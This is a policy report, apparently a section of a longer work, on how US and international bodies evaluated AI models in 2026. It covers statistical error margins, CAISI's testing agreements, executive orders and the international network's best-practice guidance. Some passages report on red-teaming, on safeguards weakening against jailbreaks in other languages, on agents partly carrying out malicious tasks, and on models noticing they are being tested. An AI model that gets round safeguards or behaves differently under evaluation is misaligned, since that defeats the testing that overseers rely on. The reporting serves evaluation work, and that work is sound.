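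### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend a related technique, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other fields but which few AI evaluators use. It analyses all the models and questions together. A simple version is

logit(*p*ᵢⱼ) = θᵢ − δⱼ, with δⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the question's difficulty. The logit is again the logarithm of the odds. CAISI used the same relation between capability and difficulty to say how many months DeepSeek V4 was behind.

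The model is "mixed" because it treats the two quantities differently. Each capability is a fixed number, since the tester wants to know about these particular AI models. The difficulties are random draws from a bell curve with spread σ, since the tester wants to know about questions beyond the benchmark. (The UK institute's HiBayES is a Bayesian relative.)

Generalized accuracy is a model's average chance of success over the whole bell curve, calculated after software has estimated the capabilities and the spread. With a capability of θ = 1 and a spread of σ = 2, a model answers a question of average difficulty correctly 73% of the time, but its generalized accuracy is only about 65%. The average is lower because a very easy question can raise the model's chance of success by at most 27 points, while a very hard one can lower it by up to 73.

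The tester's choice of what to treat as random determines what the result applies to. For example, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had several language models answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. It treated the papers as random and the questions as fixed, so its comparison extends to other papers of the same kind but not to other questions.

The simple version assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, that answers are independent once capability and difficulty are known, and that the gap between any two questions, measured in log-odds, is the same for every model. The invented benchmark above breaks the first assumption because its questions fall into two clumps. The uneven version of model B breaks the third assumption because the gap between the easy and hard questions is much smaller for B (74% against 54%) than for A (90% against 30%). An evaluator could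 add terms to the statistical model for such patterns, but would have to notice them first.

### NIST's demonstration

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, which they accessed through the developers' online interfaces. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

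NIST compared three ways of calculating the margins on GPQA-Diamond. The first, the "simple average", divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The second averages repeated runs without fitting a model, and the third is the GLMM. All of them put the scores in about the same place, but the intervals differed:

- For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals much wider than necessary, because it includes variation between questions that does not matter for a fixed set.
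- For generalized accuracy, the simple average was valid but had the widest intervals. Repeated runs narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further.

A narrower interval is an improvement only if it is still correct. Keller and colleagues report that the GLMM can produce correct estimates in simulations, where the true accuracy is known. Simulations cannot show that real benchmarks meet the model's assumptions, though NIST notes that a GLMM gives evaluators some ways to check.

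The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels hardly predicted which questions were hard for the models. The median difficulty was about the same for questions labelled "undergrad – hard", "grad – hard" and "expert", so answering "expert" questions correctly doesn't necessarily show that a model can answer harder ones. NIST suggested that different questions may be difficult for models and people, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

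The GLMM can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". The models were more consistent on each Penguins question than on each Formal Fallacies question, but their success varied more from one Penguins question to the next. Adding new questions is therefore the better way to get a more precise score on Penguins, while extra runs help more on Formal Fallacies. Inconsistency on a single question is also a large part of what the Princeton researchers later wanted CAISI to measure as reliability.

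### Where the method can mislead

The wider population of questions is usually imaginary, and Miller calls it hypothetical, infinite and unseen. GPQA-Diamond's developers, for example, did not sample science questions at random but kept only those that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Generalized accuracy on this benchmark therefore refers at best to other questions that would have passed the same filter, and an evaluator who reports it as accuracy on "science questions" is applying the interval too broadly.

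Questions also come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Neither the two formulas above nor the simple GLMM makes this correction.

The GLMM adds risks of its own. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested closely related statistical models in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical fitting methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few AI models or when their capabilities were not normally distributed. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of AI 800-3, lists "many LLMs" and benchmarks that are not very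 large among the situations that suit a GLMM. Twenty-two is a lot of AI models to test but few compared with the number of students who take a school exam, and models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. An evaluator with two or three AI models would do better with the paired calculation.

These intervals also leave out uncertainty from whatever the tester held constant. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Solomon Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

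An interval also can't correct for a poor benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises AI researchers for mostly reporting scores as if they were the capability itself. If a benchmark of maths problems really tests recall of familiar puzzles, adding similar questions will only measure recall more precisely. Contamination can make a result look more certain, because a model that has memorised the answers gets nearly every question right on every run, which shrinks both terms in the formula.

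### CAISI's own error margins

CAISI has been slow to follow the advice to say which accuracy a figure refers to. In May 2026 it reported DeepSeek V4's accuracy on each benchmark without a margin of error. In July it included standard errors in its GLM-5.2 report but did not say which kind of accuracy they referred to.

For some benchmarks, readers can calculate which kind of accuracy the reported uncertainty fits. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 ± 2.9% of 285 hacking challenges. The 2.9 points match the standard error from the simple average, √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285), which suits generalized accuracy.

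The margins for ExploitBench, the test on flaws in Chrome's code, are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 ± 1.1% on 41 flaws. If that margin accounted for the choice of flaws, the model's scores on individual flaws would have a standard deviation of only about 7 points, which is implausibly small. CAISI may have left out the variation between flaws, which would make the figure a margin for benchmark accuracy. Or it may have treated the 16 capabilities it checks per flaw as independent results, although a model that fails at an early stage of an attack will probably fail at the later ones too.

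## March to July 2026: developer agreements, government purchasing and the NIST consortium

NIST's draft on benchmarks and its advice on error margins are voluntary for everyone outside the agency. In the spring and summer of 2026, NIST also became more directly involved in testing. CAISI signed agreements with AI developers and with the government's central purchasing agency, and NIST revived its research consortium and opened a service that tests models on secret data.

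### Agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test a model before its release, assess it again afterwards, and do research with the company. If CAISI finds a problem, it can tell the developer, but any change to the product is voluntary.

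The institute had made its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not say which terms changed. One stated purpose of the agreements, taken from Lutnick's task list, is now to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

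Tests before release give the developer time to fix problems. Later tests are still necessary, because the finished product may differ from the version CAISI tested and people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions about making a toxin and answers the other ten correctly. Its score of 10% is a poor measure of its knowledge, because it might answer 80 correctly with the safeguards off. An attacker who got past the safeguards or stole the model would have access to that knowledge. Testers then need a second test, with the safeguards on, to measure how hard they are to get past. The UK institute had asked for the same kind of access in *Early lessons*.

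The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A tester may need secret questions and answers to judge whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon. Much of the necessary expertise is in other agencies, which CAISI brings in through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce.

The institute set up TRAINS in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Energy members included ten national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

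TRAINS covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members jointly develop test methods, assess risks and carry out red-teaming. They can also take part in CAISI's evaluations of developers' models. This work is for the government's own use, so a method from TRAINS becomes evaluation guidance only if CAISI publishes it.

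### What the public has seen of the evaluations

NIST reported in May that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not list the evaluations or say how many models they covered. One model could account for several evaluations if CAISI tested it in more than one domain or both before and after release.

Between its renaming and the end of July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations, all of Chinese open-weight models, which it could test without any agreement. It does not seem to have published a full report on an American model in that time, although the agreements are meant for testing American models.

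The institute then published less often. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, says Congress began asking in August why the institute had suddenly stopped releasing its reports.

CAISI has good reasons to keep some results private. A report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets, and one on an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. Without risking either, CAISI could still publish the number of models tested, the risks covered and the number of cases in which a developer changed something. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether 40 evaluations led to 40 improvements or none. In AI 800-2, CAISI advised sharing details and data where possible, but it has shared the least about its own most important tests.

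### No order made the tests compulsory

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking AI companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the testing mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days. Trump had called off a planned signing in May because he feared the order would slow American companies.

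The final order is explicitly voluntary. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section on model testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anything compulsory would need an act of Congress. Biden's order, by contrast, required developers to report their own red-team results, though not to let the government test their models.

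In its May announcement, NIST called CAISI industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. Four weeks later, Trump gave the NSA, rather than CAISI, the lead in designing a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. NIST helps to build the benchmark.

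Because the threshold depends on cyber capability, a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens might fall outside the review. CAISI's agreements are not limited to models with strong cyber capabilities. Developers also cannot work out in advance whether the review covers their models, whereas they could under Biden's order because it published a computing threshold.

The White House finished the testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies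 taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Some critics doubt that companies are free to refuse. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that in the eight weeks after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. She thinks developers probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

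The shutdown shows that the government can keep a model off the market, whatever the June order says about licensing. Outsiders cannot tell from the shutdown whether officials used that power to compel a test, and they cannot check because the framework is secret. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable. She proposes that the government publish the threshold that triggers a review and keep only the test methods secret, as it has long done with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. Developers would then know whether their models face a review, with little loss of security.

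### The agreement with the General Services Administration

Government purchasing is another route to testing, because a buyer can impose conditions that would be voluntary in a guideline. On 18 March 2026 CAISI announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and buy AI models.

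CAISI is to help GSA test performance, security and functionality in officials' actual work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises agencies guidelines on how to assess systems before deployment and tools to measure how well they perform afterwards. GSA described these as "clear evaluation guidelines and checklists" that other agencies could use for their own missions. NIST linked the agreement to the Action Plan's recommendation on helping agencies run their own evaluations.

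Neither agency gave a date, and it is unclear whether the guidelines or checklists have appeared. A federal office that wanted help in the meantime could use AI 800-2 or the TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026, but both are general. A checklist for such an office would need more specific guidance, such as how many of the office's own cases to test, who should mark the answers, and what error rate is too high for the service.

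### From the "woke AI" order to a contract clause

GSA was also drafting contract terms that would let the government test models for political content. The terms are based on two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, from Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to put both principles into their contracts for language models.

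GSA's draft clause, published in March 2026, is for its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies can buy from. It covers intellectual property, the use of government data and the reporting of security incidents. It would also give the government a right to evaluate products for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", according to FedScoop. Contractors would have to let the government use their technology for "any lawful Government purpose". A dispute over that principle had led to a government-wide ban on Anthropic.

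| Document | Whom it binds | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Heads of federal agencies | They may buy only language models that meet the two principles |
| Budget office memorandum, December 2025 | Federal agencies | They must put the principles into contracts |
| GSA's draft clause, March 2026 | Nobody as a draft; a vendor that signs a contract containing it | The vendor must allow government evaluations |
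| Agreement between CAISI and GSA, March 2026 | No vendor | CAISI helps GSA choose and run tests |

A company that does not sell to the government can ignore all four. For one that does, the clause would make a test enforceable, whereas none of NIST's guidance is. It is unclear whether GSA has adopted a final version of the clause.

"Unsolicited ideological content" is easier to test for than neutrality. A tester could give a model several hundred ordinary office tasks, such as summarising a regulation or drafting a job advertisement, and have reviewers count the answers that add a political opinion the user did not ask for. The reviewers would need a rule for borderline cases, such as a sentence encouraging disabled people to apply for a job, which one reviewer could consider ideological and another a routine legal notice. Reviewers from different political backgrounds could mark the same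 answers independently, and how often they disagreed would show how much the result depends on who reviews the answers.

Neutrality on contested questions is harder to test. CAISI used a list of Communist Party talking points to test Chinese models, but American politics has no equivalent list. The last item in the draft clause, "other factors determined by the Government", would also let officials add criteria that a vendor could not have prepared for.

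The word "bias" in the clause is broad enough to cover discrimination, so an agency could use the same right to check whether a model treats applicants unequally. It is unknown whether CAISI will help with either kind of test. FedScoop found nothing in the announcement about ideological bias, and GSA did not answer the publication's questions about the marking rubric or whether the results would be public.

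### The NIST AI Consortium

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed its consortium of outside organisations the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The consortium had been quiet for some time before then. NIST had already removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the members' terms in March 2025. It said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. The consortium has six task groups.

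| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | A draft standard for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | A toolkit for assessing risks and impacts in ARIA, NIST's programme for testing systems together with their users |
| Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranked account of gaps and open questions in evaluation science |
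| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Exchange of views on new ways to measure and evaluate AI in these fields |

The White House had told NIST to remove misinformation from its Risk Management Framework, but BENGAL works on the subject for a different audience, intelligence analysts. NIST runs the group with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to make language models reliable enough for those analysts. Despite the group's name, NIST does not list unequal treatment of people among the problems the group will work on.

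NIST said the chemical and biological group was restarting, and promised shared "insights" from it but no document. Two other groups have more concrete plans. A documentation card is a short standard form that accompanies a dataset, model or test, so that a buyer can find the same facts in the same place for every product. For a test, the useful entries would be those in a sound benchmark report.

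A "zero draft" is a proposal that NIST writes with public input and then hands to a private standards body, which can change it before adopting it. NIST had two under way. In July 2026 it released the first full draft of one, which lists the fields that public documentation for models and datasets should or could include, and took comments until 16 September. The other, on testing, was still an outline. It is meant to give organisations a general framework and will not recommend particular test methods, so it will not replace AI 800-2 or the advice on red-teaming in AI 800-1.

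NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August. Organisations with relevant skills, including foreign ones, can join. The earlier consortium had reached about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had never released any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

The new terms make it unlikely that members will fill that gap. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives a fixed statement that a member may make about its participation and warns against saying anything further. A member that wants to publish an opinion article must send NIST the text for clearance. Some control is normal in joint research, since companies may share confidential data. But a ban on all other statements would also stop a member from saying it disagreed with a draft, which readers of a consensus document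 would want to know. Comments on the zero drafts, unlike those on AI 800-2, become part of the public record.

### Testing on withheld data

In July 2026 another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations can submit a dataset with a task, a model, or both. NIST keeps the data away from model developers, runs the tests and publishes the scores. Withholding the data prevents contamination and suits owners of data they could not publish, such as hospital records.

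AITE began with three tests, all of which combine text and images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the details.

| Field | Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | A basic step in controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | Checking images of human genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

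The third measure shows how much a choice of scoring rule can matter. A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms according to how much each one costs. In its usual form it is

cost = C(miss) × P(miss) × π + C(false) × P(false) × (1 − π),

where π is the share of images that show a real event. Suppose that 1% of images do. Model A misses 10% of events and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other images. Model B misses 30% but raises false alarms on only 0.5%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, A's cost is about 0.030 and B's about 0.035, so A is better. If a miss costs only five times as much, A's cost is 0.025 and B's 0.020, and B is better. A fire service and a shopping centre could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

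The programme started very small, with results from only one unnamed open-source model that dates from autumn 2025. In its road map, NIST (2026) set out four undated phases of growth and an eventual aim of hundreds of tests. It plans a public leaderboard that gives each model's score with a measure of uncertainty, which CAISI did not give for DeepSeek V4's benchmark accuracies.

The test data stay secret only if the developer never sees them. If NIST sent test images to a company's online service, the company could in principle keep them, so NIST must either run the model itself, which is easier with open models, or trust the company. The secrecy also means that readers cannot inspect the questions for mistakes and must rely on NIST's description. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on a few tasks should not be expected to carry over to others, so AITE is most useful to someone with one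 of the same three problems. Its first tests are unrelated to national security.

The security side of NIST later took the same precaution. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests, presented DualChem, the first benchmark from its research agreement with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and that Scale held the data back from developers. About 30 models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best reached 67%. Models usually answered even questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale's research lead presented this as a study of how much uplift a novice could get, but as described, DualChem measures what models answer and how often they refuse, not uplift.

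### Independent evaluators or voluntary government testing

CAISI's agreements depend on a company's consent and on a government body that publishes little. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed an alternative in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They argue that AI companies either test their own models or choose who does, whereas the public does not have to take the manufacturer's word about cars, toys, aircraft and medicines.

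Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to create a clearinghouse, overseen by the government, that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign one to each company. Auditors would then not have to please the companies they examine to win the next contract. Industry fees would pay for the system. They prefer this to relying on a government tester because, in their view, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less expert and less independent of party politics.

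Events at CAISI in 2026 support that worry. According to América TeVé, it hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. In this position, CAISI could find it hard to publish a result that embarrassed a large American company.

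Garcia and Siegel Singh overstate the problem when they write that safety claims rely "entirely" on companies and the vendors they select, because CAISI had by then tested models dozens of times. But customers cannot check a company's claim against an unpublished evaluation, so such testing does little to reduce the public's reliance on those companies and vendors.

Voluntary government testing has advantages that an auditor would struggle to match. TRAINS gives CAISI access to nuclear laboratories and classified knowledge, which a private firm would need security clearances to use. Companies already hand over unreleased models with the safeguards off, and they may do so more readily when the tester cannot punish them. CAISI could also start at once, while the clearinghouse needs a law. The White House's main argument is about speed. Trump delayed the June order because he worried that a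 review would make American companies lose their lead over China.

The need for speed is a stronger reason to avoid long reviews than to avoid independent ones, because an independent auditor with a fixed deadline could finish within the same 30 days. The voluntary system's greater weakness is that it requires companies' consent, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. The clearinghouse would not fully solve this, because its fee structure is "opt-in".

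Some proposals would combine the two. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, argued that the government cannot verify every model and should accredit private organisations to work inside the laboratories and call in federal and state enforcers when a company fell short. OpenAI asked for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* pointed out that such a rule would favour large companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the market. That is a reason to limit the rule to the most capable models, which few small companies build.

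At the end of September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Because the accord is voluntary, its outside auditors lack the independence that Garcia and Siegel Singh wanted. Dividing the work between CAISI and accredited auditors would make more sense than choosing one system. CAISI is better placed to test for weapons risks that involve secrets, and the auditors could check companies' public claims about everything else.

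Accreditation also requires a standard. Unlike auditors of company accounts, who can apply settled rules, auditors of AI models would have only NIST's unfinished drafts: AI 800-1 on misuse, AI 800-2 on benchmarks, and the outline of a zero draft on testing.

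## July 2026: the international network's best practice document

The UK and US institutes also write guidance together, through an international network of government testing bodies. The UK and the US launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said its members aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced systems, and suggest ways to reduce harm.

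### The new name

The members met in San Diego in the first week of December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that the UK institute announced the change on 8 December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with AI. It also said that public trust was vital to adoption.

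Neither reason required the members to drop the word "safety". But the British and American governments had by then removed it from their institutes' names, so the old name no longer suited two of the founders.

The UK became Network Coordinator, with the job of helping to shape how members measure AI. On 13 February 2026, the network published the results of its San Diego meeting, which CAISI had hosted. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus and five open questions, and commits the UK to leading work to turn them into more detailed guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and says it reflects many of CAISI's efforts, such as its draft on benchmarks.

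The network finished its first best practice document in time for a July meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What the document covers

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, describes these evaluators as organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

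The document covers only automated evaluations, which the network chose because they will probably be among the first tests a new evaluator runs. It assumes the evaluator will use existing benchmarks, mostly to measure capability, and doesn't cover how to build a benchmark or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents and safeguards, assessments by experts, uplift studies, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These exclusions include most of the methods the UK and US institutes rely on for the most serious risks.

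### The recommended practices

The first steps are the same as in AI 800-2: set an objective, define what to measure, and justify the choice of benchmark. If the skill being measured has several parts, each needs its own score. The network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones. The same program could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

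When choosing a benchmark, evaluators should read some of the questions and check that the difficulty is right. A benchmark is too easy, or "saturated", when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Evaluators should also check that the questions are varied, use enough of them to detect the difference they care about, and consider whether the model has seen them in training. A human score helps readers judge whether a result of, say, 10% is good.

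The network expects evaluators to justify using automatic grading, because it can push them towards whatever a machine can easily mark. It also expects them to check the automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

For comparisons between models, the network separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator grades them. The grading should always be the same, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

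The advice on elicitation is the most specific. Evaluators should split the questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand;
- 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning.

These proportions make the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps a quarter for the final score, the margin for generalized accuracy will be about twice as wide as with all 200. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions in the first two sets matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to tune on fewer questions and test on more.

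Evaluators should record the settings that affect an answer, including the temperature, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on, and which company hosted the model. Hosts can serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. Evaluators should also record how they combine repeated attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt scores 30% on average if attempts are averaged, but about 97% if one success in ten attempts is enough.

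The network recommends that evaluation code have version numbers, interchangeable parts and a written description. Evaluators should do a small run before the full one to catch faults. They should keep complete logs of both the tested model and the model that grades it, and label each log so that nobody mistakes a trial for the final test. The network refers readers to a joint paper by the UK institute and CAISI for detail on reading logs.

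The last set of practices concerns faults in the results. Evaluators should look for cheating and report error margins and any model output that mentions being tested. They should read transcripts, especially of failed runs, and may use a language model to scan the other transcripts if they check its findings against human labels.

Evaluators should also check that the host has not served a degraded version of the model. The network suggests comparing results on the exploratory questions with the developer's published scores, but five questions are too few for this. If a fault cut a model's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the model would still get at least four of the five right more than half the time. The tuning set would be a much better check.

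### How far the members agreed

The document carries the whole network's name, and UK AISI presents it as an agreement between institutes with leading expertise. The network does not say how its members reached agreement or whether any had reservations. The network notes some open questions but, unlike CAISI in AI 800-2, does not label particular practices as established or emerging.

Three points that the members agreed on in February did not become recommended practices in the July text: that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, that reports should describe each evaluation separately, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. Preregistration (fixing the plan before collecting results) appears only in the glossary, although the network calls it best practice there.

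The document leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, what an evaluator short of money should do first, and how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model's output does not mention it.

Individual members have published answers to some of February's questions. France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it, then running light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's institute, in the post published by ISED, favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive material such as questions on weapons. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators need to test whole applications because those are what people use.

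The document's largest gap is guidance on testing agents. The network says that testing them raises extra problems with reliability, designing the software around the model, and setting up a secure environment. It refers readers elsewhere for all three, including to AI 800-2 and METR's protocol. UK AISI says agents will get particular attention in the next round of best practices. The network's members had already run a large joint test of agents a year before the document came out.

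### The joint tests behind the practices

The document does not cite the network's joint tests, so any link between them has to be inferred from its content. The clearest link is to the first test, which the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that all three tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks but got different scores.

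| Institute | GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |

On GSM8K, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, yet their first results were more than six points apart. By sharing code and logs, the institutes traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much they allowed the model to write. Singapore's score then rose to nearly match the US score.

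The differences on SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that have no answer, were partly deliberate. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two gave basic instructions. The scores differed by more than nine points even though nobody had made a mistake.

The two results match the network's later distinction. The trouble with extracting answers is a reason to use identical grading, and the SQuAD2.0 scores are a reason for evaluators to record how much they tuned each prompt. The pilot also led the institutes to discuss preregistration, so its absence from the main text of the July document is more surprising.

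The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated over 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A language model and human annotators both judged the answers. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in other languages.

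The automatic judge's grades differed from human grades on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. These results strongly support checking automatic grades against human ones, and doing so separately in each language. The network does not ask for separate checks by language. Vij and colleagues also found literal translation inadequate, a point the July document does not make.

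The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The automatic judges disagreed with people more often than in the second exercise, though the tasks and models were different. Some judges passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, while people failed it for partly complying.

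Another group, from the UK, the EU and Australia, varied the settings on two sets of hacking challenges. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. Raising the temperature worsened one model's results but not the other's, although UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* and the full report differ on which model it was. On one set, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. These faults are good evidence for the July advice to read the transcripts of failed runs.

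The US is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of one benchmark. American influence on the July document came mostly through AI 800-2.

### Comparison with the US draft

The two documents follow much the same sequence, but CAISI wrote AI 800-2 for a wider audience and covered more in it.

| Point | Network document | AI 800-2 |
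|---|---|---|
| First step | Define the objective before choosing a benchmark | The same |
| Tuning for performance | "Capability elicitation", with suggested sizes for the three sets of questions | "Performance optimisation", one of four principles for designing a test |
| Agents | Out of scope | Covered |
| Reporting | Asks for error margins but leaves out interpretation | A full stage on uncertainty, disclosure and careful claims |

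The network refers readers to AI 800-2 for more detail at almost every step. This avoids duplication, but AI 800-2 is still a draft. NIST could rewrite or withdraw it without asking the other nine members, and the network's document would then lack much of its supporting detail.

### What a shared document can do

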